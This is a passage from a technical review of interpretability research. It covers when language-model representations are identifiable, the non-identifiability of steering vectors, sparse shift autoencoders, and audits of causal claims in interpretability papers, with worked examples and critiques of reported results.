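| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something similar happened with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one training run, the vectors for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another, between those for cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation after alignment was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The experiment therefore shows only that equally good models can have different representations, which is less surprising. The models also had only two coordinates for ten classes, which leaves few ways to arrange them.

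The same study shows that two models' vectors must be similar if their predictions are close enough under a stricter distance, which compares how the log-probabilities vary across inputs and across labels, including unlikely ones. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the vectors have $M$ coordinates, then their dissimilarity, after allowing for suitable linear maps, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so for GPT-2 small, where $M = 768$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00065. The bound was already too loose to be informative for the CIFAR-10 models. In experiments on artificial data, networks with wider layers (up to 256 units) had closer predictions and more similar vectors, even where the bound gave no guarantee.

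Nielsen and colleagues point out that language models often process contexts in which only a few next tokens are plausible, as in the counterexample. But many other contexts allow a wide range of next words, and in those the training data constrain far more of the log-ratios than a single image label does. These small experiments cannot settle which effect is stronger in large language models.

### Earlier layers

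The theorem covers only the vectors that enter the final matrix. In an earlier layer, one model could store a number $t$ where another stores $t^3$, as long as the second model's next layers take the cube root. The two models would make the same predictions, but their activations would not be linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues call identifiability for intermediate layers an open problem. This matters for interpretability because most of the circuits, subspaces and dictionaries that researchers study are in intermediate layers.

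Roeder and colleagues compared layers in the four published sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model, reduced the activations to their principal components and looked for the best linear alignment between each pair of models. The last layers were much more correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This result agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the four models have different widths and do not make the same predictions. In a separate experiment on small image models, vectors from different training runs became more linearly similar with more data, longer training and wider layers.

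The proof also doesn't cover models that apply a nonlinear function to their logits before the softmax. It doesn't cover two models with different vocabularies either, although Marconato and colleagues expect a version of their theorem to hold for the tokens that both models share.

### Choosing one geometry

Since predictions do not determine angles, a claim that two concepts have perpendicular directions needs a rule for measuring angles. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed one in 2023, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Their "causal inner product" of two directions $u$ and $v$ among the token vectors is

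$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^{\top} C^{-1} v$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the vocabulary.

Park and colleagues narrow the choice of inner product by assuming that if two concepts can each change without the other, such as a word's gender and its language, their directions should be perpendicular. To get a formula from this, they also assume that such concepts are statistically independent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. Several inner products satisfy these conditions, and the inverse covariance is the simplest.

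*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same choice as a change of coordinates. One multiplies the token vectors by a suitable matrix and the context vectors by its inverse transpose, then measures ordinary angles. Probing and steering directions can then share one space, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits the causal inner product with unifying the two. But every invertible matrix gives the same softmax, so no test of the predictions can show that the chosen matrix is the right one.

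The new rule makes the angles in the stretched copy match those in the original. For context vectors, the matching inner product uses $C$ instead of its inverse, and it equals the covariance of the two contexts' logits over the vocabulary. The cosine between P and Q is then the correlation between (0, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 3), which is −0.80 in both models. Such angles are the same in any two models with equal predictions.

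But the two models also agree when the covariance counts the first token twice, with a value of −0.73 in both, so their agreement is not evidence for the assumption about meaning. A vocabulary includes word fragments and rare strings, and its makeup depends on the tokenizer, so it is not obvious why a uniform draw from it should make gender and language independent.

Nielsen and colleagues also cite an argument for ordinary angles. Kornblith and colleagues hold that a similarity measure should ignore rotations but not stretching, because relative scale matters for tasks and for how gradient descent behaves. This is a reason to think training might favour some scales over others, even though the predictions do not fix them.

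*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Suppose two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear transformation turns one's vectors into the other's. It then makes sense to say that a linear probe can read a concept, but saying that two concepts are perpendicular requires allowing only rotations or adopting a rule such as the causal inner product.

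### From shared vectors to concepts

These theorems relate one model to another, but none of them shows that a direction corresponds to a human concept. Two models could share a direction that has no meaning to people. Marconato and colleagues note, for example, that the difference between the token vectors for "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the difference between the vectors for two other random strings.

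To connect the vectors to concepts, one has to assume something about how text arises. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with hidden variables behind the text, but required that the text reveal them completely. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relaxed that requirement. In their model, a hidden list of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, and the two are independent once $c$ is known. They conclude that

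$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

where the vector in brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concept values. So the model's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the hidden concepts. If two contexts differ in only one concept, the difference between their vectors then depends on that concept through $A$, which would explain why probes and difference vectors work.

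The result needs several assumptions:

- The language model has learned the true next-token probabilities.
- Its token vectors are diverse, as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- The tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, both on their own and once the context is known.

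The last assumption partly conflicts with the purpose of the theorem. The matrix $A$ is built from the differences between the concept probabilities that those tokens imply, so tokens that keep the error small also carry little information about the concepts. $A$ also cannot be inverted if the concepts have more combinations than the vector has coordinates. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, while GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so the vector would not determine all the probabilities.

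Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theory on simulated data and on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. They know the hidden concepts in the simulations, but for real text they have to rely on concepts that people labelled, which may not be the ones that generated the text.

Even if the formula holds exactly, $A$ is unknown and mixes the concepts together. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* defines a concept's direction more strictly, requiring that moving a context vector along it leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged. This condition refers only to predictions, so it still holds after any invertible linear map. But the researcher has to supply the list of attributes, and finding a direction for one of them requires data in which that attribute is known to change, such as paired prompts.

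## Steering vectors, and what paired prompts can identify

To find the direction of a concept such as formality, researchers often write pairs of prompts that differ in it. One prompt might ask for a professional email about the last quarter, and its partner for a text message to a friend about the same thing. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations, and the researcher adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

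$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big], \qquad \tilde h(x) = h(x) + \alpha v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at some layer on the last token of the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

The claim that adding $v$ makes the output more formal describes the effect of an intervention, which anyone with the weights can measure. Calling $v$ the model's own variable for formality is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model produces this direction when it reads formal text and that later layers use it. More pairs make the estimate of $v$ more precise, but they don't make this stronger claim more likely. The pair above also differs in medium and audience, so its $v$ includes those differences.

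### Many vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour can't determine its steering vectors. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. For small $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J(x)v$. If a direction $v_0$ is in the null space of $J(x)$, meaning $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then steering with $v$ or $v + v_0$ has approximately the same effect on the logits.

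Suppose a model has three tokens and an activation with two coordinates, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction (1, −2) is in the null space, so one can add any multiple of it to a steering vector:

| Vector | Change in logits | Cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ = (1, 1) | (3, −3, 0) | 1 |
| (2, −1) | (3, −3, 0) | 0.32 |
| (3, −3) | (3, −3, 0) | 0 |
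| (4, −5) | (3, −3, 0) | −0.11 |

But $J$ may not have a null space. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary, and language models have many more tokens than activation coordinates. If the last row of the example were (0, 0.5), then $v$ would raise the third logit by 0.5 and (3, −3) would lower it by 1.5. No direction would leave all three logits unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that $J$ can have full rank, but argue that in practice most directions have very little effect. Many vectors would then be nearly equivalent, which is weaker than the exact equivalence in their proof. $J$ also differs between prompts, and two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference is in the null space for every prompt. The proof also holds only to first order, with an error that grows as $\alpha^2$.

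Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure $J$ directly. They collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 such directions among 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 among 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. These counts are poor evidence about the null space of $J$. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's directions would have shown no variation whatever the null space was. Pushing activations along a direction in which they never vary can also have a large effect, as with the dormant direction in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that they did not check whether the directions without noticeable variation are those that $J$ maps to zero.

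### The tests on Llama and Qwen

The researchers steered the instruction-tuned versions of both models at the middle layer, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector came from 50 pairs of prompts, and pretrained classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. In most tests, they compared $v$ with $v + v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random direction perpendicular to $v$. They also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. The cosine similarity between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

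They measured the difference in outputs with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. They treated the outputs as equivalent when the size of $d$ was below 0.2.

| Comparison with $v$ | Size of $d$ over the ten combinations of trait and model | Combinations above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random perpendicular directions | 0.045–0.206 | 1 |
| 10 random perpendicular directions | 0.059–0.186 | 0 |
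| 50 random perpendicular directions | 0.080–0.291 | 3 |
| First principal component | 0.005–0.252 | 2 |

The paper describes every value in the first row as below 0.2, but the value for sentiment in Qwen is 0.206. That value fell to 0.150 with ten directions, so the error matters little by itself.

A more serious problem is that the paper reports no effect size for $v$ against no steering. Suppose $v$ raises the average formality score from 0.50 to 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $d$ between $v$ and no steering is 0.1, and no steering would count as equivalent to $v$. If $v$ instead raised the score to 0.80 and another vector raised it to 0.78, the same $d$ of 0.1 would be impressive, because the other vector would reproduce nearly all of $v$'s effect. The paper plots scores against steering strength and states that the vectors reliably shift behaviour, but without the effect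 sizes a reader can't tell which case applies.

The comparison with the principal component adds to this doubt. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since a direction and its opposite explain the same variance. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, $d$ was only 0.19. If both vectors had a large effect in the same direction, flipping the principal component's sign would roughly reverse its effect, and the two would no longer be equivalent. If neither had much effect, the sign wouldn't matter.

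The random directions may also have been too short to make a difference. $v_\perp$ had length 1 in the classifier tests, but the paper doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ had length 5, its cosine with $v + v_\perp$ would be 0.98.

In a separate test of the logits, Venkatesh and Kurapath did match the lengths. Adding $v_\perp$ moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as $v$ had, so these directions were clearly not in the null space. The researchers instead emphasise that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further still, and they take the ratio of the two distances, 0.47 to 0.73, as confirmation of equivalence. But replacing $v$ removes one vector and adds another, while the perpendicular test only adds one. If all directions had equally large and unrelated effects, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the five values for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. The lower values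 for Llama also fit this explanation, because $v$ moved that model's logits more than a perpendicular vector did.

In another test, $d$ between $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to more variable classifier scores for these traits. But $d$ is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, so more variable scores would make $d$ smaller for the same difference.

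Their main conclusion is still right, and a simpler argument supports it. The average formality score over a set of prompts is a single number, so to first order it responds to movement along only one direction of the activation. Any two vectors with the same component along that direction change the score equally, whatever their other 4,095 coordinates are. This is true even if $J$ has no null space. A researcher who has only a trait score therefore can't claim to have found the model's own direction.

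Activations provide evidence beyond the model's behaviour. All four vectors in the three-token example have the same effect on the output, but if formal and casual prompts produce activations that differ by (1, 1), only $v$ describes that difference.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Sparse shift autoencoders learn from such differences, and the pairs may differ in several unknown ways at once. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced them in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). One of their pairs describes a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one. Three of the five concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same.

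The model assumes that an activation is a linear function of the concepts behind the text, $z = Ac$. For a pair of texts, let $\delta^c$ be the change in concepts and $\delta^z$ the change in activation. Concepts that never change within a pair drop out, which leaves

$$\delta^z = A_V\,\delta^c_V$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs. A language model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but $V$ can be much smaller. The autoencoder has a linear encoder $r$ and a linear decoder $q$, up to constant terms, and solves

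$$\min_{r,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \delta^z - q(r(\delta^z)) \big\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta^z) \rVert_0 \le \beta$$

The constraint limits how many concepts may change in an average pair. Each column of the decoder matrix is a candidate steering vector.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Activations are linear in the concepts | The direction for politeness depends on the language |
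| The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent | More concepts vary than the activation has dimensions |
| The changes span every combination of the varying concepts | Sentiment and topic always change in the same proportion |
| For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes to every other concept | Topic changes only when sentiment does |
| The sizes of the changes vary continuously | Every change from English to French is the same step |

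Under the first three assumptions, a perfect reconstruction determines the changes in concepts up to an invertible linear map. Under all five assumptions, and with $\beta$ equal to the true average number of changed concepts, the decoder is $A_V D P$, where $D$ rescales the columns of $A_V$ and $P$ reorders them, so each column of the decoder is the direction of one concept.

Every prompt pair can change more than one concept. With three concepts, it is enough for some pairs to change the first and second, some the first and third, and some the second and third. Each concept then stays fixed in some pairs while the other two change.

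The proof shows that mixing the concepts makes the average code less sparse. Suppose sentiment has direction $s$ and topic has direction $t$. A third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third only topic, and a third both. The table gives the number of entries needed to describe each kind of pair, first with the true directions and then with $s$ and the blend $s + t$.

| Pairs that change | $s$ and $t$ | $s$ and $s + t$, changes of varied size | $s$ and $s + t$, every change one step |
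|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

When the sizes of the concept changes vary, the true directions give a sparser code than the wrong ones. If every change is exactly one step, a pair that changes both concepts lies along $s + t$, and the wrong directions give an equally sparse code.

### Two concepts that always change together

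Now suppose sentiment has the direction (2, 1) and topic has the direction (0, 1), and every pair changes both, by varying amounts. The blends (1, 0) and (1, 1) describe the differences equally well:

| Difference in activation | Amounts of sentiment and topic | Amounts of (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1 and 3 | −2 and 4 |
| (4, 1) | 2 and −1 | 3 and 1 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the data exactly and use two entries per pair, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them. But steering along (1, 0) would raise sentiment by half a unit and lower topic by half a unit. If the two concepts also changed in a fixed proportion, all the differences would lie on one line, and we could recover only the combination. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make the same point in their position paper.

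The method can recover both directions only if each concept sometimes changes without the other. If sentiment sometimes changes alone but topic changes only when sentiment does, the method recovers the direction for sentiment. But the vector for topic can contain any amount of the sentiment direction without making the code less sparse.

Joshi and colleagues say that suitable pairs are easy to get because any two texts from a dataset will do. But random pairs differ in so many ways that nearly every concept belongs to $V$. The number of varying concepts could easily exceed the number of dimensions, which would violate the second assumption and remove the main advantage of working with differences. Pairs that hold most concepts fixed are safer, though they take more work to make.

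### Experiments with sparse shift autoencoders

The clearest support for the theorem comes from synthetic data with known concepts. In a test with ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in a pair, the average correlation between the method's learned concepts and the true concepts matched to them was 0.993, where 1 is perfect. The same model without the sparsity constraint scored 0.769.

For language models, they used final-layer activations. These are some of the scores for Gemma-2-2B, with the best ordinary sparse autoencoder and a probe trained on labels for comparison:

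| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French word pairs | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Changes to French or to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Only one concept varies in the first row, so that dataset can't test whether the method separates concepts. The large gain in the third row is more relevant, but it nearly vanished in Pythia-70M, where the new method scored 0.71 and a published autoencoder scored 0.70. On sycophancy in Pythia, the new method did worse than the autoencoder (0.43 against 0.49).

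Several conditions of the theorem also didn't hold in these experiments. The theorem assumes that concepts change continuously, but many of them were binary, such as masculine and feminine. Training limited the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries. The theorem also assumes one learned coordinate for each varying concept, but the experiments used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions, because nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text. On the word pairs, the extra coordinates lowered the correlation used to measure identifiability from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but they produced steering vectors closer to the real differences between held-out pairs.

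In other tests, an English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations generalised well to words for household objects. Vectors from ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on the household objects. A gender vector made Gemma use female pronouns when continuing prompts about a chief executive, and it did so at lower strengths than a vector from the public Gemma Scope autoencoders. The researchers picked the gender vector by its correlation with gender labels, so labels were still useful for identifying which concept a vector represents.

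Even perfect recovery of the direction would establish only how a concept changes the activations. Testing whether later layers use that direction still requires an intervention.

### Concepts from conditions and behaviours

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover concepts without recovering every causal variable behind the data. According to Joshi and colleagues' summary, the method uses datasets that each satisfy a condition on some concept, such as a collection of formal texts, and recovers the linear subspaces that represent the concepts, up to a linear map. That is enough for a linear probe, but steering along a recovered direction might still change several concepts. Separating them requires additional pairs in which only one concept changes.

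Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (2025), use the model's behaviour instead of paired prompts. In their example, a model reads a short biography and says whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters, while for accountants it says yes more often if the person is a man. Its probability of answering yes therefore falls into four ranges, which serve as behaviour classes: high-income occupations, low-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, and women in medium-income occupations. Researchers can find these classes by clustering the model's output probabilities, so they don't have to label gender or occupation.

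A concept differentiates two classes if changing it alone can move some input from one class to the other, and changing any other single concept never can. Gender does this for the two medium-income classes. The method assumes that every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes, and that the probability of each class has the form

$$p(c \mid z) \propto \exp(w_c^{\top} z)$$

where $z$ is the vector of concepts. A learned layer on top of the model predicts the class from a few coordinates. For each pair of classes, training also looks for two inputs whose coordinates differ in only one place. Predicting the class determines the concepts up to a linear map and a constant shift, and the one-coordinate differences improve this to order and scale.

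On synthetic data with two concepts and linear mixing, the correlation with the true concepts was 0.99, compared with 0.60 and 0.76 for two baselines without this constraint. With three concepts and nonlinear mixing, the correlation was about 0.9.

The assumption excludes some simple behaviours. If a model outputs yes when exactly one of two features is present, changing either feature flips the answer, so neither differentiates yes from no. A yes-or-no classification also has only one pair of classes, so it can identify at most one concept. Goyal and colleagues apply their method to refusal as well, but acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption there.

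### When a concept occupies a block

A concept may need several coordinates, and some methods identify only the block of coordinates that belongs to it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* connects this kind of guarantee to causal abstraction. Each variable of the high-level algorithm has its own block, and an intervention sets the entire block to a chosen value. Suppose someone rewrites the representation in new coordinates and updates the record of which coordinates belong to which variable. The main theorem is that every such abstraction still holds if and only if the change of coordinates is an invertible map within each block, followed by a reordering of coordinates.

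Mixing two blocks shows what can go wrong. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1 and represent separate variables, and replace them with

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. In the new coordinates, setting $x_1$ to 0 means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$. This is no longer an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value, and recovering $x_1$ now requires both coordinates. A particular abstraction can survive some mixing, so the theorem describes only the changes that are safe for all of them.

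The theorem covers replacing a whole block, but not steering by addition. Suppose one model stores a concept as $t$ and another stores it as $t^3$. Setting the first coordinate to 2 corresponds to setting the second to 8, whatever the current value of $t$. But raising $t$ by 1 corresponds to adding 7 to the second coordinate if $t$ is 1, and 19 if $t$ is 2, so no fixed steering vector in the second model matches adding 1 to $t$ in the first.

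The four approaches need different data and offer different guarantees:

| Work | Data | Main condition | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and colleagues | A dataset for each condition on a concept | Concepts are linear in the representation | Concept subspaces, up to a linear map |
| Joshi and colleagues | Pairs with several unknown changes | Every concept stays fixed in some pairs, and those pairs change all the others | One direction per varying concept, up to order and scale |
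| Goyal and colleagues | Texts grouped by the model's behaviour | Each concept differentiates some pair of behaviours | The concepts behind the behaviour, up to order and scale |
| *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* | Blocks that another method has identified | Interventions set whole blocks | The meaning of each block, but not of its coordinates |

A sparse shift autoencoder trained only on pairs like the professional email and the text message to a friend could not separate formality from medium. The researcher could add pairs of emails to the same person, one formal and one casual, and pairs of an email and a text message that are equally casual. The degree of formality would also have to vary from pair to pair.

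## What published papers claim and what their evidence supports

Two position papers from 2026 examine how often published work makes stronger causal claims than its evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods used to support them, and Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would connect the methods to the claims.

### Refusal on three levels

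Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to show which claims each of the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy permits. A probe that predicts refusal from one layer's activations supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from those activations.

Suppose that overwriting those activations raises the number of refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 10 to 80. The researcher can say that the intervention causes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that it has found the only refusal mechanism or that it will work on new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The totals also don't show what happened to any single prompt. The intervention may have turned up to 10 of the original refusals into compliance, so it turned between 70 and 80 of the 90 original compliant responses into refusals.

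A counterfactual question asks whether the model would have refused one particular prompt with different activations, and the answer applies to no other prompt.

### The wording of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two levels, one for its method and one for its wording.

| Level | Examples of methods | Examples of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing, recording which autoencoder features are active | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
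| Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering, DAS | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher level than its method. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level in 76 claims, typically because a patching result was described as "the circuit". It was two levels in the other 23, as when a paper reports a successful probe and concludes that the model "encodes" something. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

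The coding was strict about wording. It counted "may encode" as "encodes", and if a paper's abstract said "the circuit", it ignored any later admission that other circuits might exist. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a measure of how readers could take the wording, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are wrong. The rate fell to 47.0% when they excluded 12 gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb.

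The paper gives 47–54% as the robust range, but its own data suggest a much wider one. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the original annotations under human oversight, and people set up checks of 43 claims against the source papers. Seven language models, including Opus, then classified all 186 claims using the same instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus found a gap in 41.9% of claims using a single fixed prompt, 11.6 points below its original figure.

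The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 for agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The seven models reached 0.66 for the level of the method but only 0.56 for the level of the wording. All seven chose the same level for the wording in 34.4% of claims. Even high agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learned from much of the same text.

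Part of the difficulty is that the coding rules conflict on the word "encodes". The codebook puts it on the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it on the level of association. A paper that probes a model and writes "encodes" therefore has the largest possible gap between claim and evidence under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. "The circuit" raises a different problem because it implies that only one circuit fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues explain that uniqueness isn't a matter of levels, since an intervention can be the right kind of evidence and still be consistent with several circuits. The audit is good evidence that the field has no settled vocabulary, but "about half" is too precise a summary of its results.

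### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. One person coded the papers by searching their main text. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying under what conditions it would support the claim, and three did this in part. The other two kept validation separate from identification, and both were critiques of existing methods.

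They then had two people independently code 30 papers, using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers contains a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders could establish only that no abstract mentioned one. The result would have been the same if all 30 papers had such a section and left it out of the abstract.

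| Question | Same answer | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove it wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

A Cohen's κ of 0.26 means that agreement was low after correcting for chance. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement over disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to recognise. The disagreement could equally come from asking people about the contents of papers they hadn't read. For the last question, the count ranges from 19 of 30, if disagreements are resolved in the papers' favour, to 26, if they are resolved against them.

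Some of the descriptions of earlier work are also inaccurate. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads to find the indirect object circuit, but the circuit has 26. They code that paper as having no test that could prove it wrong, though Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was complete and reported sets of heads for which it failed the test badly. Lin and Liu also criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing the possibility of parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. The original paper had already described backup heads that take over when the main ones are off.

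By contrast, they are too skeptical of sparse autoencoders. They note that larger dictionaries contain features missing from smaller ones, and infer that the decomposition may be arbitrary up to rotation. If it were, two training runs would share almost no directions, but Paulo and Belrose found that 42% matched.

### A disclosure norm from econometrics

The proposal that Lin and Liu draw from the audit doesn't depend on the exact counts. Economists still argue about identification, but a paper that claims a causal effect normally opens with its strategy and assumptions, so critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this habit without having to adopt the economists' methods. They suggest that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists, and they sketch how the indirect object paper could have met them. With that paper's own results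 filled in, the disclosure might look like this:

| Requirement | Indirect object circuit |
|---|---|
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal | A causal claim about 26 heads in GPT-2 small, on 15 sentence templates |
| Name the identification strategy | Path patching, then mean ablation of all other heads |
| Number the assumptions and defend them | The circuit includes every pathway that matters; patching activates no parallel circuit; the logit difference captures the behaviour |
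| Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it | With the same heads removed from both, circuit and model differed by up to 3.09 logits |
| Say what changes if an assumption fails | The circuit reproduces most of the average behaviour, but it isn't a full list of the heads involved |

The original paper already contained almost everything in the right-hand column. Under the norm, the failed completeness test would have appeared next to the claim it limits, and readers might then have quoted it as often as the 87% faithfulness score.

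One objection is that authors would fill the section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should insist on assumptions that some finding could contradict. Another objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need causal theory. They reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. To avoid the norm, authors might delete the word "causal" and keep the claim. Eight of the ten abstracts in the first audit already implied their causal claims without stating them.

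### Counterfactuals for a single prompt

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about a model's output "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". One of their examples is the question of what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have written if its layer 5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in".

If the model always outputs its most likely token, rerunning the prompt with a changed activation shows what the model would have output had the activation been different. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when activation patching coincides with a counterfactual. The two always coincide when the researcher has the prompt, specifies which activation to change, and lets everything downstream recompute.

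Their doubts are better founded when the question is underspecified. After replacing an activation, the researcher can either freeze later attention patterns or let them change. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, freezing them removed 89% of the effect. Both versions are exact counterfactuals, and "what would the model have done?" could refer to either. The answer to a question about a high-level variable, such as harmfulness, also depends on the rule for computing it from the activations. Rerunning one prompt gives no information about untested prompts unless there is some reason to expect the model to behave similarly on them.

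### Sampled text

Chat models usually choose each token at random, according to the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it complies with a harmful request, and an edit to the model lowers the probability of compliance from 10% to 2%. Now take a saved reply in which the original model complied. If the random draw stays the same and the edit never turns refusal into compliance, the probability that the edited model would have refused is 80%, because a fifth of the draws that led to compliance still do. New samples from the edited model refuse 98% of the time because they use new random draws.

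Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, extend this idea to whole texts. They describe the choice of the token at position $t$ as

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big]$$

where $\ell_t(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ given the text so far, and $u_t(w)$ is independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Taking the highest total selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. All the randomness is now in $u$, so the counterfactual text is whatever the edited model produces with the same noise.

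For a text whose noise nobody recorded, they sample noise that could have produced it:

1. At each position, draw a total score for the token that occurred, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w e^{\ell_t(w)}$.
2. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winner's score.
3. Subtract the logits from the scores to get the noise.
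4. Run the edited model and add this noise to its logits. Past the end of the original text, use new noise.

With the unedited model, this noise reproduces the original text exactly, so any difference within its length comes from the edit.

The answer still depends on the assumed sampling method. Suppose a model gives Paris, Rome and London probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and outputs Paris. An edit then changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A simple sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per city, each as long as the city's probability, and picks the city whose segment contains a random point. The table gives the edited model's counterfactual output under this sampler, for two orders of the cities, and under the Gumbel method.

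| Sampler | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point; order Paris, Rome, London | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Random point; order Paris, London, Rome | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gumbel noise | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

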